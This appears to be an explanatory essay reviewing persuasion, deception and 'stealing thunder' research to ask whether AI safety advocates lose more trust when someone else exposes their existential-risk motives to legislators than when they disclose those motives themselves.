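# Disclosed and Exposed Motives: What Persuasion Research Predicts for AI Safety Advocates

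## The choice between stating a motive and risking its exposure

Some people who campaign for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) do so because they think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent catastrophe on a similar scale. Many officials find that worry strange or remote. An advocate who expects this reaction can state the worry anyway, or can leave it out and argue for the same law on grounds the official already accepts, such as crime. AI safety advocates disagree about which course is wiser, and *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and OliviaJ, 2023) is a debate on the question. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the relevant research comes from psychologists and communication scholars studying trials, advertising, corporate crises and public health.

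### A hypothetical meeting

In an invented case, an advocate asks a state legislator for a bill that would require companies to test their AI models before release. Her main worry is that a future model could escape human control and cause human extinction, and she thinks mandatory testing might give some warning. In the meeting, she talks only about fraud and cyberattacks. Everything she says is true, and she believes it. Criminals do use AI for both, and she expects testing to help, but she would not have made the trip for those reasons.

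*Strategic framing* here means stressing true reasons chosen because they will persuade, while leaving one's main reason unstated. The alternative is *candor*, which means telling the audience one's real concern and motive from the start.

If the legislator never learns that the advocate is worried about extinction, her motive stays *unexposed*, and he judges both her and the bill by what she told him about fraud.

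The advocate could instead have *disclosed* her motive by saying that she fears extinction most, that she knows many people doubt it, and that the bill is worth passing just to reduce fraud. Her listener may think less of her immediately, but her opponents would have no hidden motive to reveal.

The motive is *exposed* if he learns it from someone else. A lobbyist for an AI company sends him an essay that the advocate published two years earlier, in which she put the chance of extinction at one in five. The legislator now has to reinterpret a meeting that he remembers as being about fraud, and he has the lobbyist's description of her motive to go on, which is unlikely to be a kind one. (If the lobbyist gets to him before the meeting, that is exposure too, but the advocate then speaks to a listener who already knows.)

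She might also tell him herself three weeks later, once he has agreed to sponsor the bill. This is *late disclosure*, in which the speaker reveals the motive only after the audience has taken in the message. It helps separate two explanations of why exposure might hurt. If late disclosure reduced his trust in her as much as exposure, the timing would be the likely cause. If it reduced his trust no more than disclosure at the start, the damage would seem to come from hearing about the motive from somebody else.

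### Emphasis, omission, paltering and lying

"Framing" can mean several acts that an audience has reason to judge differently. The mildest is choosing what to emphasize. For example, an advocate might tell a legislator in her first minute that extinction worries her most, then spend the next twenty on fraud because he knows that subject. He can still ask about extinction, so it would be unfair to call this deception.

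In the original case, she leaves out her main reason. She argues that testing would reduce fraud and cyberattacks, and her own motives never come up.

Paltering goes further. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In the paper's example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her during negotiations that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but they lead the candidate to think that the recruiter has other good people to hire. The advocate would be paltering if she truthfully told the legislator that she had spent the past month talking to fraud victims, hoping he would take this as the reason for her visit. The paper calls this an unprompted palter. A prompted palter answers a direct question, as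 when the legislator asks what worries her most about AI and she replies that fraud losses in his state doubled last year.

Lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires the speaker to make the statement to another person and intend that person to believe it. The advocate lies if she tells the legislator that extinction plays no part in her thinking.

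Deceiving differs from lying. The same entry gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving doesn't require a false statement, so a palter can deceive without being a lie. A lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone, because the definition requires that someone come to hold the false belief.

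Philosophers disagree about whether omission can be deception, and omission is the case that matters most here because strategic framing usually relies on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan hold that a person can deceive someone merely by allowing him to go on without a true belief. James Mahon, who wrote the entry, has argued against counting such cases because withholding a truth leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a position in between, counting deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

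If Ellin is right, the advocate's case depends on whether the legislator ends up believing something false, presumably that fraud and cyberattacks are why she came. There is a good argument that he would, because someone who lists reasons for a bill normally invites the listener to take them as her own. The US Supreme Court drew a related distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a dispute over what companies must tell investors. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Sonia Sotomayor separated pure omissions, where a speaker is silent and nothing in the circumstances gives the silence a meaning, from half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. She compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. An advocate who gives her two lesser reasons and withholds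 the main one seems closer to telling a half-truth.

However, legislators hear from lobbyists all day and may not assume that the arguments they hear are the lobbyists' real motives. A steelmaker who wants a tariff, for example, talks about jobs. If a legislator assumes that every visitor has picked her arguments to suit him, an advocate doesn't mislead him by leaving out her motive. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Messinger and Critch propose a standard that allows for such expectations. People may keep things private as long as each layer of what they show "hides but does not mislead" about the layer beneath, so that someone who gets to know them better is not shocked by the kind of thing they learn. The advocate could probably meet this standard by saying in one sentence that she has larger worries about AI, which she will leave aside unless he wants to hear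 them.

The FTC, the US agency that polices advertising, treats a statement or omission as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is also material, meaning that it bears on their decisions. That rule does not govern talks with legislators, but the idea of materiality also applies to an advocate who leaves out her motive. Her motive could be material even if the text of the bill would be the same either way, because when a legislator asks her which tests the law should require, her answer will depend on what she is afraid of.

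An audience can fairly describe lying and successful paltering as deception. The same is true of an omission when a reasonable listener would take the stated reasons for the main ones and the speaker knows it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the opening case meets that standard. Applying evidence from experiments on outright lies to this case is therefore risky, because an omission may well harm the speaker less.

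### Trust in the speaker, agreement and support

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. A legislator who repeats an advocate's figures at a hearing without checking them is vulnerable in this sense.

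On this account, three judgments about the other person affect trust. *Ability* covers skill and knowledge in a particular domain, so he might trust the advocate on software testing and distrust her on drafting a statute. *Benevolence* is how much he believes she wants to do him good, apart from any profit to herself. *Integrity* is his perception that she keeps to principles he finds acceptable, and it depends partly on whether her actions match her words.

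Judgments of an advocate's ability, benevolence and integrity can change separately. A legislator who finds talk of extinction silly may think less of the advocate's ability whether he hears of that concern from the advocate or from someone else. If he learns that the advocate concealed it, he has a further reason for distrust, which bears mainly on integrity. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has had much chance to observe benevolence, which describes a first meeting between an advocate and a legislator fairly well. They built their model for two specific parties within an organization, so it applies less closely to a newspaper reader who will never meet the advocate.

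Trusting the speaker is also different from agreeing with the message or supporting the policy. The legislator might distrust the advocate but accept that AI fraud is growing, and vote for the bill because banks in his district want it. He might also find her honest and capable and still vote no. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when an outside control would punish deceit, when they have little at stake, or when the other party's motives clearly lead that party to do what they want. Some researchers ask people to rate a speaker's honesty, while others record a verdict or an attitude, and one of these can fall without the others falling.

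### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from between-subjects experiments, in which each participant sees only one version of the material. A researcher might randomly divide 200 people into two groups of 100, show each group a different version of the advocate's speech, and ask everyone to rate her trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike in everything else, including how trusting their members are. If the ratings then differ by more than chance would readily produce, that is evidence that the change in the speech caused the difference. The design also resembles real conditions, because a legislator meets only one version of the advocate.

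The simplest result is the *mean difference*. If one group's average rating is 4.6 and the other's is 4.0 (numbers invented for illustration), the difference is 0.6 of a point. This is easy to grasp but hard to compare with a study that used a 9-point scale. Researchers therefore often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their group's average. The result is the *standardized difference*, or Cohen's *d*:

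d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the standard deviation is calculated using both groups. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the invented experiment gives d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, a difference of half a standard deviation.

A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Some researchers use it to report the difference between two experimental groups. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives a conversion from d that comes to about r = d / √(d² + 4) for large groups of equal size. Other researchers correlate two things they measured but did not manipulate, such as how open people think a speaker is and how far they trust her. That kind of r cannot establish cause, since people who already like the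 speaker may rate her highly on both.

The effect size d is easier to grasp as the chance that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group. *Not normal* (2026), a simulation study of effect sizes, gives the formula for this chance as Φ(|d|/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

| Standardized difference d | Correlation r, equal groups | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring group gives the higher rating |
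|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 71% |

Researchers commonly label d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1. Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that an r of .05 explains very little about any single event but may have real consequences before long as events repeat. An advocate who meets hundreds of officials therefore has reason to care about small effects.

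Every estimate also has sampling error. In the invented experiment, the 95% confidence interval around d = 0.5 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, or from a small effect to a large one. A study of that size that detects no difference has therefore not shown that there is none. Lakens adds that even analyses pooling many studies may overestimate an effect because of publication bias, which means that striking results are published more often than dull ones.

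### Why two conditions are not enough

An experiment with two groups can show whether an audience loses more trust in a speaker when someone else exposes her motive than when she states it at the start. But an advocate can't decide what to do from that comparison alone, because she is choosing between candor, which discloses her motive, and strategic framing, which may or may not lead to exposure.

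The *break-even probability* is the chance of exposure above which disclosing a motive leaves a speaker with more expected trust than strategic framing. Calculating it requires three levels of trust: with the motive disclosed, unexposed, and exposed. Suppose an experiment finds average trust of 4.5 after disclosure and 3.5 after exposure. If trust would have been 4.6 with the motive unexposed, a speaker who avoids exposure gains only 0.1 points over disclosing. If it would have been 6, she gains 1.5 points, though the gap between disclosure and exposure is one point in both cases. An experiment comparing disclosed with unexposed motives omits the trust lost through exposure, and one comparing unexposed with exposed motives omits the trust lost through disclosure.

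The cleanest test would give different groups the same message from the same speaker, with one group for each of the three outcomes and ideally another for late disclosure, and ask every group the same questions about trust. Without such a test, researchers can try to link two-condition studies that share an outcome. Standardized differences put the results into common units, but they don't remove the differences between the situations studied, such as a juror hearing about a witness's criminal record and a legislator hearing about an advocate's fear of extinction.

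## Theories of why a hidden motive costs trust

Whether a result about jurors applies to legislators depends on why the hidden fact reduced trust. If jurors trusted a witness less because they felt deceived, a legislator who felt deceived would probably react similarly. If the jurors instead took the witness's silence as a sign of guilt, there is less reason to expect the same reaction from a legislator who never noticed that the advocate had left anything out. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions.

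### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that listeners ask themselves why a speaker took a position. The facts may support it, or the speaker may be biased. Listeners suspect a *knowledge bias* when they think the speaker's own view of the facts is skewed, for instance because she has heard only one side. They suspect a *reporting bias* when they think she knows the truth but is unwilling to say it.

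*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side in a speech. The researchers varied whether he had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

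Participants thought the lawyer sincere but biased when his speech fitted his environmental past, and he persuaded them less than when it went against that past. They thought him insincere when the speech fitted what his audience wanted to hear, and again he was less persuasive. Wood relates this to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners *discount* the facts as an explanation for what a speaker says when he has another reason to say it. They give the facts more weight (*augmentation*) when he speaks despite pressure to say something else, which is why speaking against one's own interest raises credibility.

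The effect may be more of a bonus for surprising speakers than a penalty for predictable ones. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

If the advocate discloses her fear of extinction, the legislator has little reason to suspect a reporting bias, because she is saying something that may make her look foolish. He can still suspect a knowledge bias, perhaps because she spends her days with people who share her fear, in which case he would think her honest but mistaken. If a lobbyist exposes her motive instead, the legislator has reason to suspect both biases. Exposure should therefore reduce his trust more than disclosure would, and most of the difference should appear in ratings of her honesty. Even if her motive is never exposed,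 he might trust her somewhat less, since a legislator known for his interest in fraud expects visitors to talk about fraud.

Wood suspected that augmentation has a limit. If a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own, the listener may not believe that the facts led anyone to it, however much the speaker risked by stating it. She designed an experiment to test this, in which students read moderate or extreme arguments about restricting pornography on campus. An official who finds talk of extinction absurd might react this way. Candor might persuade him that the advocate is honest without making him take extinction more seriously.

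Researchers who study confessing first later borrowed the argument about self-interest, as Kotowski (2004) recounts in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*. Kotowski also retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's observation of a waiter who would warn customers that a dish wasn't good that night and recommend something slightly cheaper. The customers concluded that he was on their side, ordered more and left him larger tips. The tactic would presumably have failed with a customer who had seen him use it at another table.

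### Recognizing persuasion and suspecting motives

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) developed a theory of *persuasion knowledge*, which they argued earlier research had ignored. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about others' attempts to influence them, and they use it to interpret and resist those attempts. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, it includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, how well the tactics work and whether they are appropriate.

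Suppose the legislator notices that the advocate's examples of fraud all come from his own district. He now hears not only facts about fraud but also an attempt to win him over, and he has to decide how to respond. He could discount her figures, ask what else she wants, or go along with her because he wants a fraud bill anyway. Friestad and Wright call this shift the change-of-meaning principle, though researchers who study confessing first use the same name for a different idea. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of followers who took influencers' posts for friendly recommendations until they learned about sponsorship.

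A listener who is told the speaker's motive at the start can weigh each argument with it in mind, while one who learns of it through later exposure has to go back over arguments he has already accepted. The model does not predict which reduces trust more, because that depends on whether the listener thinks the tactic was fair. A legislator used to lobbyists might not mind the exposure, while a newspaper reader might feel cheated. This makes the model weak for prediction, since almost any result can fit it afterward.

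Later work narrowed this theory somewhat. According to the course notes, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people's inferences about a persuader's motive depend on how easily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A legislator between two votes may have little to spare, but when a lobbyist sends him the advocate's old essay, the motive comes to mind without effort.

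Sometimes a listener suspects a motive without knowing what it is. The psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues studied this state, starting from people's tendency to infer lasting traits from behavior that the situation can entirely explain (Gilbert and Malone, 1995, *The Correspondence Bias*). People who learned that someone had acted under instructions still judged his character by his actions. People who had reason to think that he was trying to ingratiate himself, or to get out of an unwanted job, were more careful. They considered several explanations and put off judging him, but were willing to judge once further information made the rival explanations less plausible.

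That could favor disclosure, at least with an audience that is already suspicious. An advocate who says what worries her most gives the legislator one motive to assess. If she says nothing, he is left wondering whether she works for a rival company. But a legislator who wasn't suspicious may become so when she brings up her motives. Fein's research also suggests that when a person's motives could affect the people judging him, suspicion may make them think less of him even if they aren't convinced that an ulterior motive influenced what he did. So a hint from the lobbyist might be enough, even without the essay.

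### Hypocrisy as a false signal

Hypocrites condemn conduct that they engage in themselves. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue that condemning a behavior signals that one doesn't do it, and that people resent hypocrites for sending this signal falsely, rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants read about wrongdoing such as doping on a track team and cheating on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they had no information about how the character behaved. In a second study, condemning an act did more for a character's reputation than plainly saying he didn't do it. A third study compared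 two people who illegally downloaded music. Participants judged the one who condemned the practice more harshly than the one who falsely denied doing it.

That last result complicates the idea that an omission should harm a speaker less than a lie. The condemner made no false statement about himself, but he misled people more effectively than the liar did and was judged more harshly for it. An advocate who speaks with feeling about fraud victims may also give a stronger impression of her motive than if she had said "fraud is why I came." But she condemns nobody for having a different motive, so the experiment supports this claim about her only by analogy.

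In the fourth study, the researchers added "honest hypocrites," who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about whether it was wrong. In a fifth study, confessing to an equally serious but unrelated wrong didn't help, which suggests that confession works by correcting the specific false impression that the condemnation creates.

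If motives work like misdeeds, disclosing a motive should remove the penalty for misleading people but leave any penalty for the motive itself. A legislator who dislikes worries about extinction would still dislike them if an advocate disclosed them as her reason for wanting a bill. If she hid that reason and it was exposed, she would face both penalties. Admitting something else, such as that her organization takes money from a technology billionaire, would not protect her if she had misled him about why she wanted the bill.

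People are not always judged so favorably for being honest about their failings. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. People who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, were judged more harshly than hypocrites who said that lying is never acceptable and then lied. The researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology adds that government officials expected this kind of candor to be more damaging than hypocrisy.

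The two findings are compatible if audiences care about the standard a speaker upholds. Jordan's honest hypocrites still called the conduct wrong, whereas the people in the later studies defended a looser standard. An advocate who says "extinction is my main worry" resembles the first group. One who says "I choose my arguments to suit whoever I'm meeting" is closer to the second, and may lose more trust by saying so than by keeping quiet.

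The penalty for hypocrisy also varies. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude that hypocrites sometimes fare worse than ordinary wrongdoers. In two studies with 962 participants, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (2025) found that people blamed someone more for environmentally damaging acts if that person had spoken up for climate protection. The penalty was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the hypocrite was on the participant's political side. An exposed advocate could therefore keep her allies' trust but lose the trust of the officials she most needed to persuade.

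### Silence as bad news

Economists start from what a listener should infer when a speaker says nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, showed that a listener can learn as much from silence as from speech. Their argument is usually called *unraveling*.

Suppose a legislator who knew an advocate's real motive would trust her at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 out of 10, depending on the motive, and that the five kinds of motive are equally common. Each advocate can either stay silent or prove her motive without effort or expense, but she can't lie. If everyone stays silent, he trusts them all at the average, which is 6. The advocates at 8 and 10 do better by disclosing. That leaves the silent advocates at 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 4, so the advocate at 6 discloses too. The average for those still silent falls to 3, so the advocate at 4 discloses. Only the advocate at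 2 has no reason to disclose, and the legislator correctly takes silence to mean a 2.

At the end of this process, disclosure never hurts anyone, because silent advocates get the lowest score. Exposure doesn't hurt either. The legislator already assumed the worst about anyone who kept quiet, so a lobbyist's revelation can only confirm his view or improve it. In real scandals exposure does hurt, probably because these assumptions fail. The legislator may not realize there is a further motive to ask about. Motives are also hard to prove. The advocate can show him an old essay about extinction, but she can't prove that she has no other reason.

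Even when the assumptions hold, people may not reason this far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to be lenient tended to withhold more.

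Hiding a motive can benefit an advocate when receivers are this naive. Suppose the legislator in the example is completely naive and trusts every silent advocate at 6. An advocate whose motive would lower that trust to 4 gets 4 if she discloses it. If she hides it, she gets 6, or 4 if someone exposes her, so she never does worse by hiding, however likely exposure is. Disclosing is better only if exposure drops her below 4, which requires a penalty for the concealment on top of the audience's dislike of the motive. The research on reporting bias and false signals gives reasons to expect such a penalty, but the unraveling argument does not.

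Because feedback is important, audiences will probably differ. A legislator who has dealt with lobbyists for twenty years has often found out later what they wanted, but a voter who reads one opinion piece about AI gets no such feedback about the writer's motives.

### An honest adviser who fears for her reputation

In the unraveling argument, silent speakers are hiding something the listener would count against them, like a seller with a faulty car. This poorly describes an advocate who believes the legislator would want the bill even more if he understood the danger. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models a speaker more like her.

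His example is a social scientist advising a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she said so, the policymaker would take her advice seriously, but he would also think it more likely that she is racist, because a racist adviser would say the same thing. He would then discount her advice on other subjects. Even if she isn't vain, she may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment, because she cares about future policies and wants him to listen to her about them.

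The formal model has two rounds. Translated to AI, it goes as follows:

- The danger is either high (1) or low (0), with equal probability. The adviser privately forms an assessment that is correct with probability γ, which is more than one half and less than 1.
- With probability λ she is "good," meaning that she wants exactly what the legislator wants. Otherwise she is "bad" and wants the strictest possible law whatever the danger. The legislator doesn't know which, so λ is her reputation.
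- She reports "high" or "low." Talk costs her nothing and she can't prove what her assessment was.
- The legislator chooses a level of strictness, *a*. His loss is the square of the gap between *a* and the true danger, so his best choice is the probability he gives to high danger.
- The true level of danger becomes public. He revises his opinion of the adviser, and they play again with a new problem.

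In the last round nobody has a reputation left to protect. The good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always says "high." After "low," the legislator knows that the adviser is good and sets *a* = 1 − γ. After "high," he sets

a = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

With γ = 0.75, a value Morris uses, this is 0.75 if he trusts the adviser completely, 0.58 if he thinks she is equally likely to be good or bad, and 0.5, the same as without advice, if he is sure she is bad. A better reputation therefore gives the good adviser more influence when she has a real danger to report.

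Now go back to the first round and suppose that the good adviser tells the truth there too. The bad adviser says "high" whenever she thinks the danger is high, and with probability ν when she thinks it is low. If an adviser says "high" and the danger does turn out to be high, Bayes' rule gives her new reputation:

λ′ = λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν])

This is always lower than λ, because ν is above zero, which makes a bad adviser more likely than a good one to have said "high." The good adviser therefore loses reputation for a warning that events have confirmed. The table shows how much she loses when λ starts at 50%, γ is 0.75, and the bad adviser cares equally about both rounds, in which case the bad adviser always says "high."

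| Report | True danger | Chance that the adviser is good, afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Either | 100% |
| High | High | 43% |
| High | Low | 20% |

A good adviser who thinks the danger is high has to choose between an honest report, which leads to a better law this time, and a false "low", which gives her more influence next time. With the numbers in the table, Morris's formulas imply that lying becomes worthwhile once the second decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the first. An advocate who regards a state fraud bill as practice for a later federal law could well be in that position.

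The legislator knows this too. If good advisers often say "low" when they think the danger is high, he learns less from it, so a false "low" does less damage to the current law and becomes more tempting. Saying "high" then does more harm to an adviser's reputation, and eventually the bad adviser stops saying it as well. Morris proves that if the second round is important enough, the first-round advice conveys no information. He notes that this outcome is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

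Judging advisers by their advice gives biased advisers a reason to tone down what they say, and it can help the legislator identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from honest warnings the legislator never hears.

The model fits a well-meaning advocate because she hides something her listener would want to know so that she can be useful to him later. Both can end up worse off. The model also implies harm to people outside the meeting. If every advocate who fears extinction talks about fraud instead, officials can't tell from the silence about extinction whether people who study AI are worried about it.

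However, Morris's adviser misreports her assessment, while the advocate in the opening case says only true things. The adviser's motive is also never exposed in the model, because the legislator learns how dangerous AI was but not what the adviser believed. Morris does note that concern for her reputation could keep the adviser honest if she could later prove what she had observed. Old essays and podcast interviews are roughly this kind of evidence, although an advocate's opponents can use them too. This suggests that advocates with a long public record have less to gain from shading their advice.

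The results also depend on which biases the listener suspects. If he thinks the adviser might be biased in either direction, such as toward banning AI or toward protecting its makers, honest reporting is still possible when the model allows only two reports. With a finer scale, advisers tend to shift their reports toward the middle. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to distinguish herself from biased advisers. Chen and Ishida (2015) show in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* that unbiased experts will sometimes take the unpopular position to improve their reputations.

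### Where the theories disagree

Experiments can help decide between these accounts on several points:

- Does exposure cost more trust than disclosing the same motive? It should if listeners punish reporting bias or false signals. In the unraveling argument only the motive matters, so it makes no difference who reveals it. Forehand and Grier's experiment on companies' motives bears on this question.
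- Does disclosure cost anything compared with a motive that stays unexposed? Full unraveling implies that it doesn't. Morris's model implies that it does when the stated view is one that a biased adviser would also express, and naive listeners would have the same effect. Fein's work suggests that the answer depends on whether the audience was suspicious to begin with.
- How much does timing matter? If persuasion knowledge works by letting people resist arguments as they hear them, telling them beforehand should reduce agreement more than telling them afterward. If people mainly resent a false impression, late disclosure should anger them because they have already acted on it. Eagly and colleagues' argument would still give the speaker some credit for volunteering the information.
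- Which judgment of the speaker falls? Knowledge bias implies doubts about her grasp of the facts, reporting bias implies doubts about her honesty, and in Morris's model the listener doubts that she wants what he wants. Many experimenters combine such ratings into a single credibility score. Kotowski objects that two speakers can then get the same score for different reasons.
- Do experienced audiences react less? Jin and colleagues' results suggest that people who get repeated feedback are less easily taken in by silence, so exposure should surprise them less. An experienced legislator could still punish an advocate whom he had taken for an exception.

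## Courtroom and crisis experiments on confessing first

Trial lawyers have advised one another for decades to bring up a client's worst fact before the other side does. Psychologists use *stealing thunder* to mean revealing damaging information about oneself before another party does. In their experiments, *thunder* is damaging information that an opponent or other third party reveals. This research bears directly on whether exposure hurts a speaker more than disclosure does. The match with AI advocacy is imperfect because the speakers nearly always confess to a misdeed or defect, whereas the advocate would be confessing to a belief.

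### The first mock trials

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the lawyers' advice on college students. In the first study, 257 of them read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version nobody mentioned a damaging fact about the defendant, which Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, describe as two earlier convictions for the same crime. In another version the prosecutor brought it up. In the third, the defense attorney brought it up and the prosecutor then repeated it. A further 148 students heard a civil negligence trial with similar variations, where the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness and he could raise it himself. (A Justice Department abstract of Williams and colleagues' paper gives the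 first sample as 1,257, which is a misprint.)

The three versions correspond to the unexposed, exposed and disclosed outcomes, so the design includes every condition a break-even calculation needs. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it damaged raised it first. This happened in the assault trial even though the prosecutor went over the same fact after the defense attorney admitted it. A path analysis, which checks whether a set of correlations fits a proposed chain of causes, suggested that confessing made the speaker more credible and that this credibility affected the verdicts.

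In a 2004 review of the field, Kotowski found a common ranking in experiments on trials and politics. Speakers were most persuasive when nobody revealed the damaging information, less persuasive when they confessed it, and least persuasive when someone else exposed it. An advocate would therefore persuade best if her motive never came out, but disclosing it herself would hurt her less than being exposed.

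In some experiments, confessing first did the confessor little harm. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes a 1992 experiment by Baldwin in which a politician running for reelection had been involved in a scandal. When he revealed it himself, participants liked him almost as much, and were almost as willing to vote for him, as participants who heard of no scandal. Kotowski reports a similar result from unpublished work by Ondrus and Williams.

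### A politician who explains his confession

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports more detailed figures. In its main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian Wallace, a politician who publicly opposed corruption but whose team had accepted donations from someone on a list of prohibited donors. In every version, he had returned the money. One group learned about the donations from the committee that oversees them, and the other four learned about them from Wallace. Of those four, one read no further explanation, one read that he had come forward because he didn't want to break the public's trust and thought dishonesty unjust, one read how he and his team had found the problem through an extensive investigation, and one read both explanations. All participants rated Wallace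 on scales from 1 to 9.

| How participants learned of the donations | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee revealed them | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Wallace revealed them | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Wallace also said why he was confessing | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Wallace also said how he found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Wallace gave both explanations | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

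Confessing raised Wallace's trustworthiness by 0.99 points (*t* = 2.52). A *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when *t* is beyond about 2. Saying why he confessed added another 0.88 points (*t* = 2.26). The plain confession raised his credibility by only 0.56 points compared with exposure (*t* = 1.40), a difference that could well be chance.

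The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, totaling 1,573 undergraduates in Canada and Spain. Some read about a doctor whose patient suffered complications after he failed to provide proper care. Across all six experiments, people who confessed were rated more trustworthy than people who were exposed (t = 6.97), and explaining the reason raised trustworthiness further (t = 3.61). If the conditions were about equal in size, these values imply standardized differences of roughly 0.5 and 0.3.

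Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report the same correlation, r = .13, for both comparisons and conclude that the explanation roughly doubled the benefit of confessing. The two correlations can't be equal if one t value is nearly twice the other and the groups are of similar size. Explaining the confession probably added about half as much benefit as the confession itself.

The experiment may understate the effect of a confession that people notice, because many students who read Wallace's confession apparently didn't register that he had revealed his behavior himself. When asked whether somebody else had revealed it, they gave an average answer of 5.35 out of 9, compared with 6.75 in the committee group.

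The researchers left out a version in which Wallace did nothing wrong, partly because they had little doubt that the wrongdoing would lower his ratings. Their figures therefore don't measure what an advocate loses by disclosing a motive that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

They do suggest that she should say why she is telling the legislator. A sentence such as "you should know what drives me before you decide how far to rely on me" resembles Wallace's explanation. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues expect explanations to help only when they reflect well on the speaker. Their example of one that would not is a person who confesses because an employee has threatened to report him. An advocate who said she was mentioning extinction because a lobbyist had found her old essay would presumably gain little from her explanation.

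A confession may also have to be specific. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar, 2021) compared vague, moderately specific and highly specific confessions in four studies. The highly specific ones protected both the speaker's reputation for honesty and people's overall opinion of him. Vague and moderately specific ones gave weak and limited protection, and even the combined studies showed no evidence that either kind improved the overall opinion. The researchers mention George W. Bush, who admitted to past drinking problems without mentioning a drunk-driving conviction.

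This is awkward for an advocate who hopes to meet the onion test by saying only that she has "larger worries" about AI. She might pass and still get little protection if the lobbyist later shows the legislator what those worries are. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues describe the politician's confession in their own study as only moderately specific, and it raised his trustworthiness by a full point. The amount of detail needed probably depends on what the audience would otherwise feel the speaker was still hiding.

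### Conditions that weaken the effect

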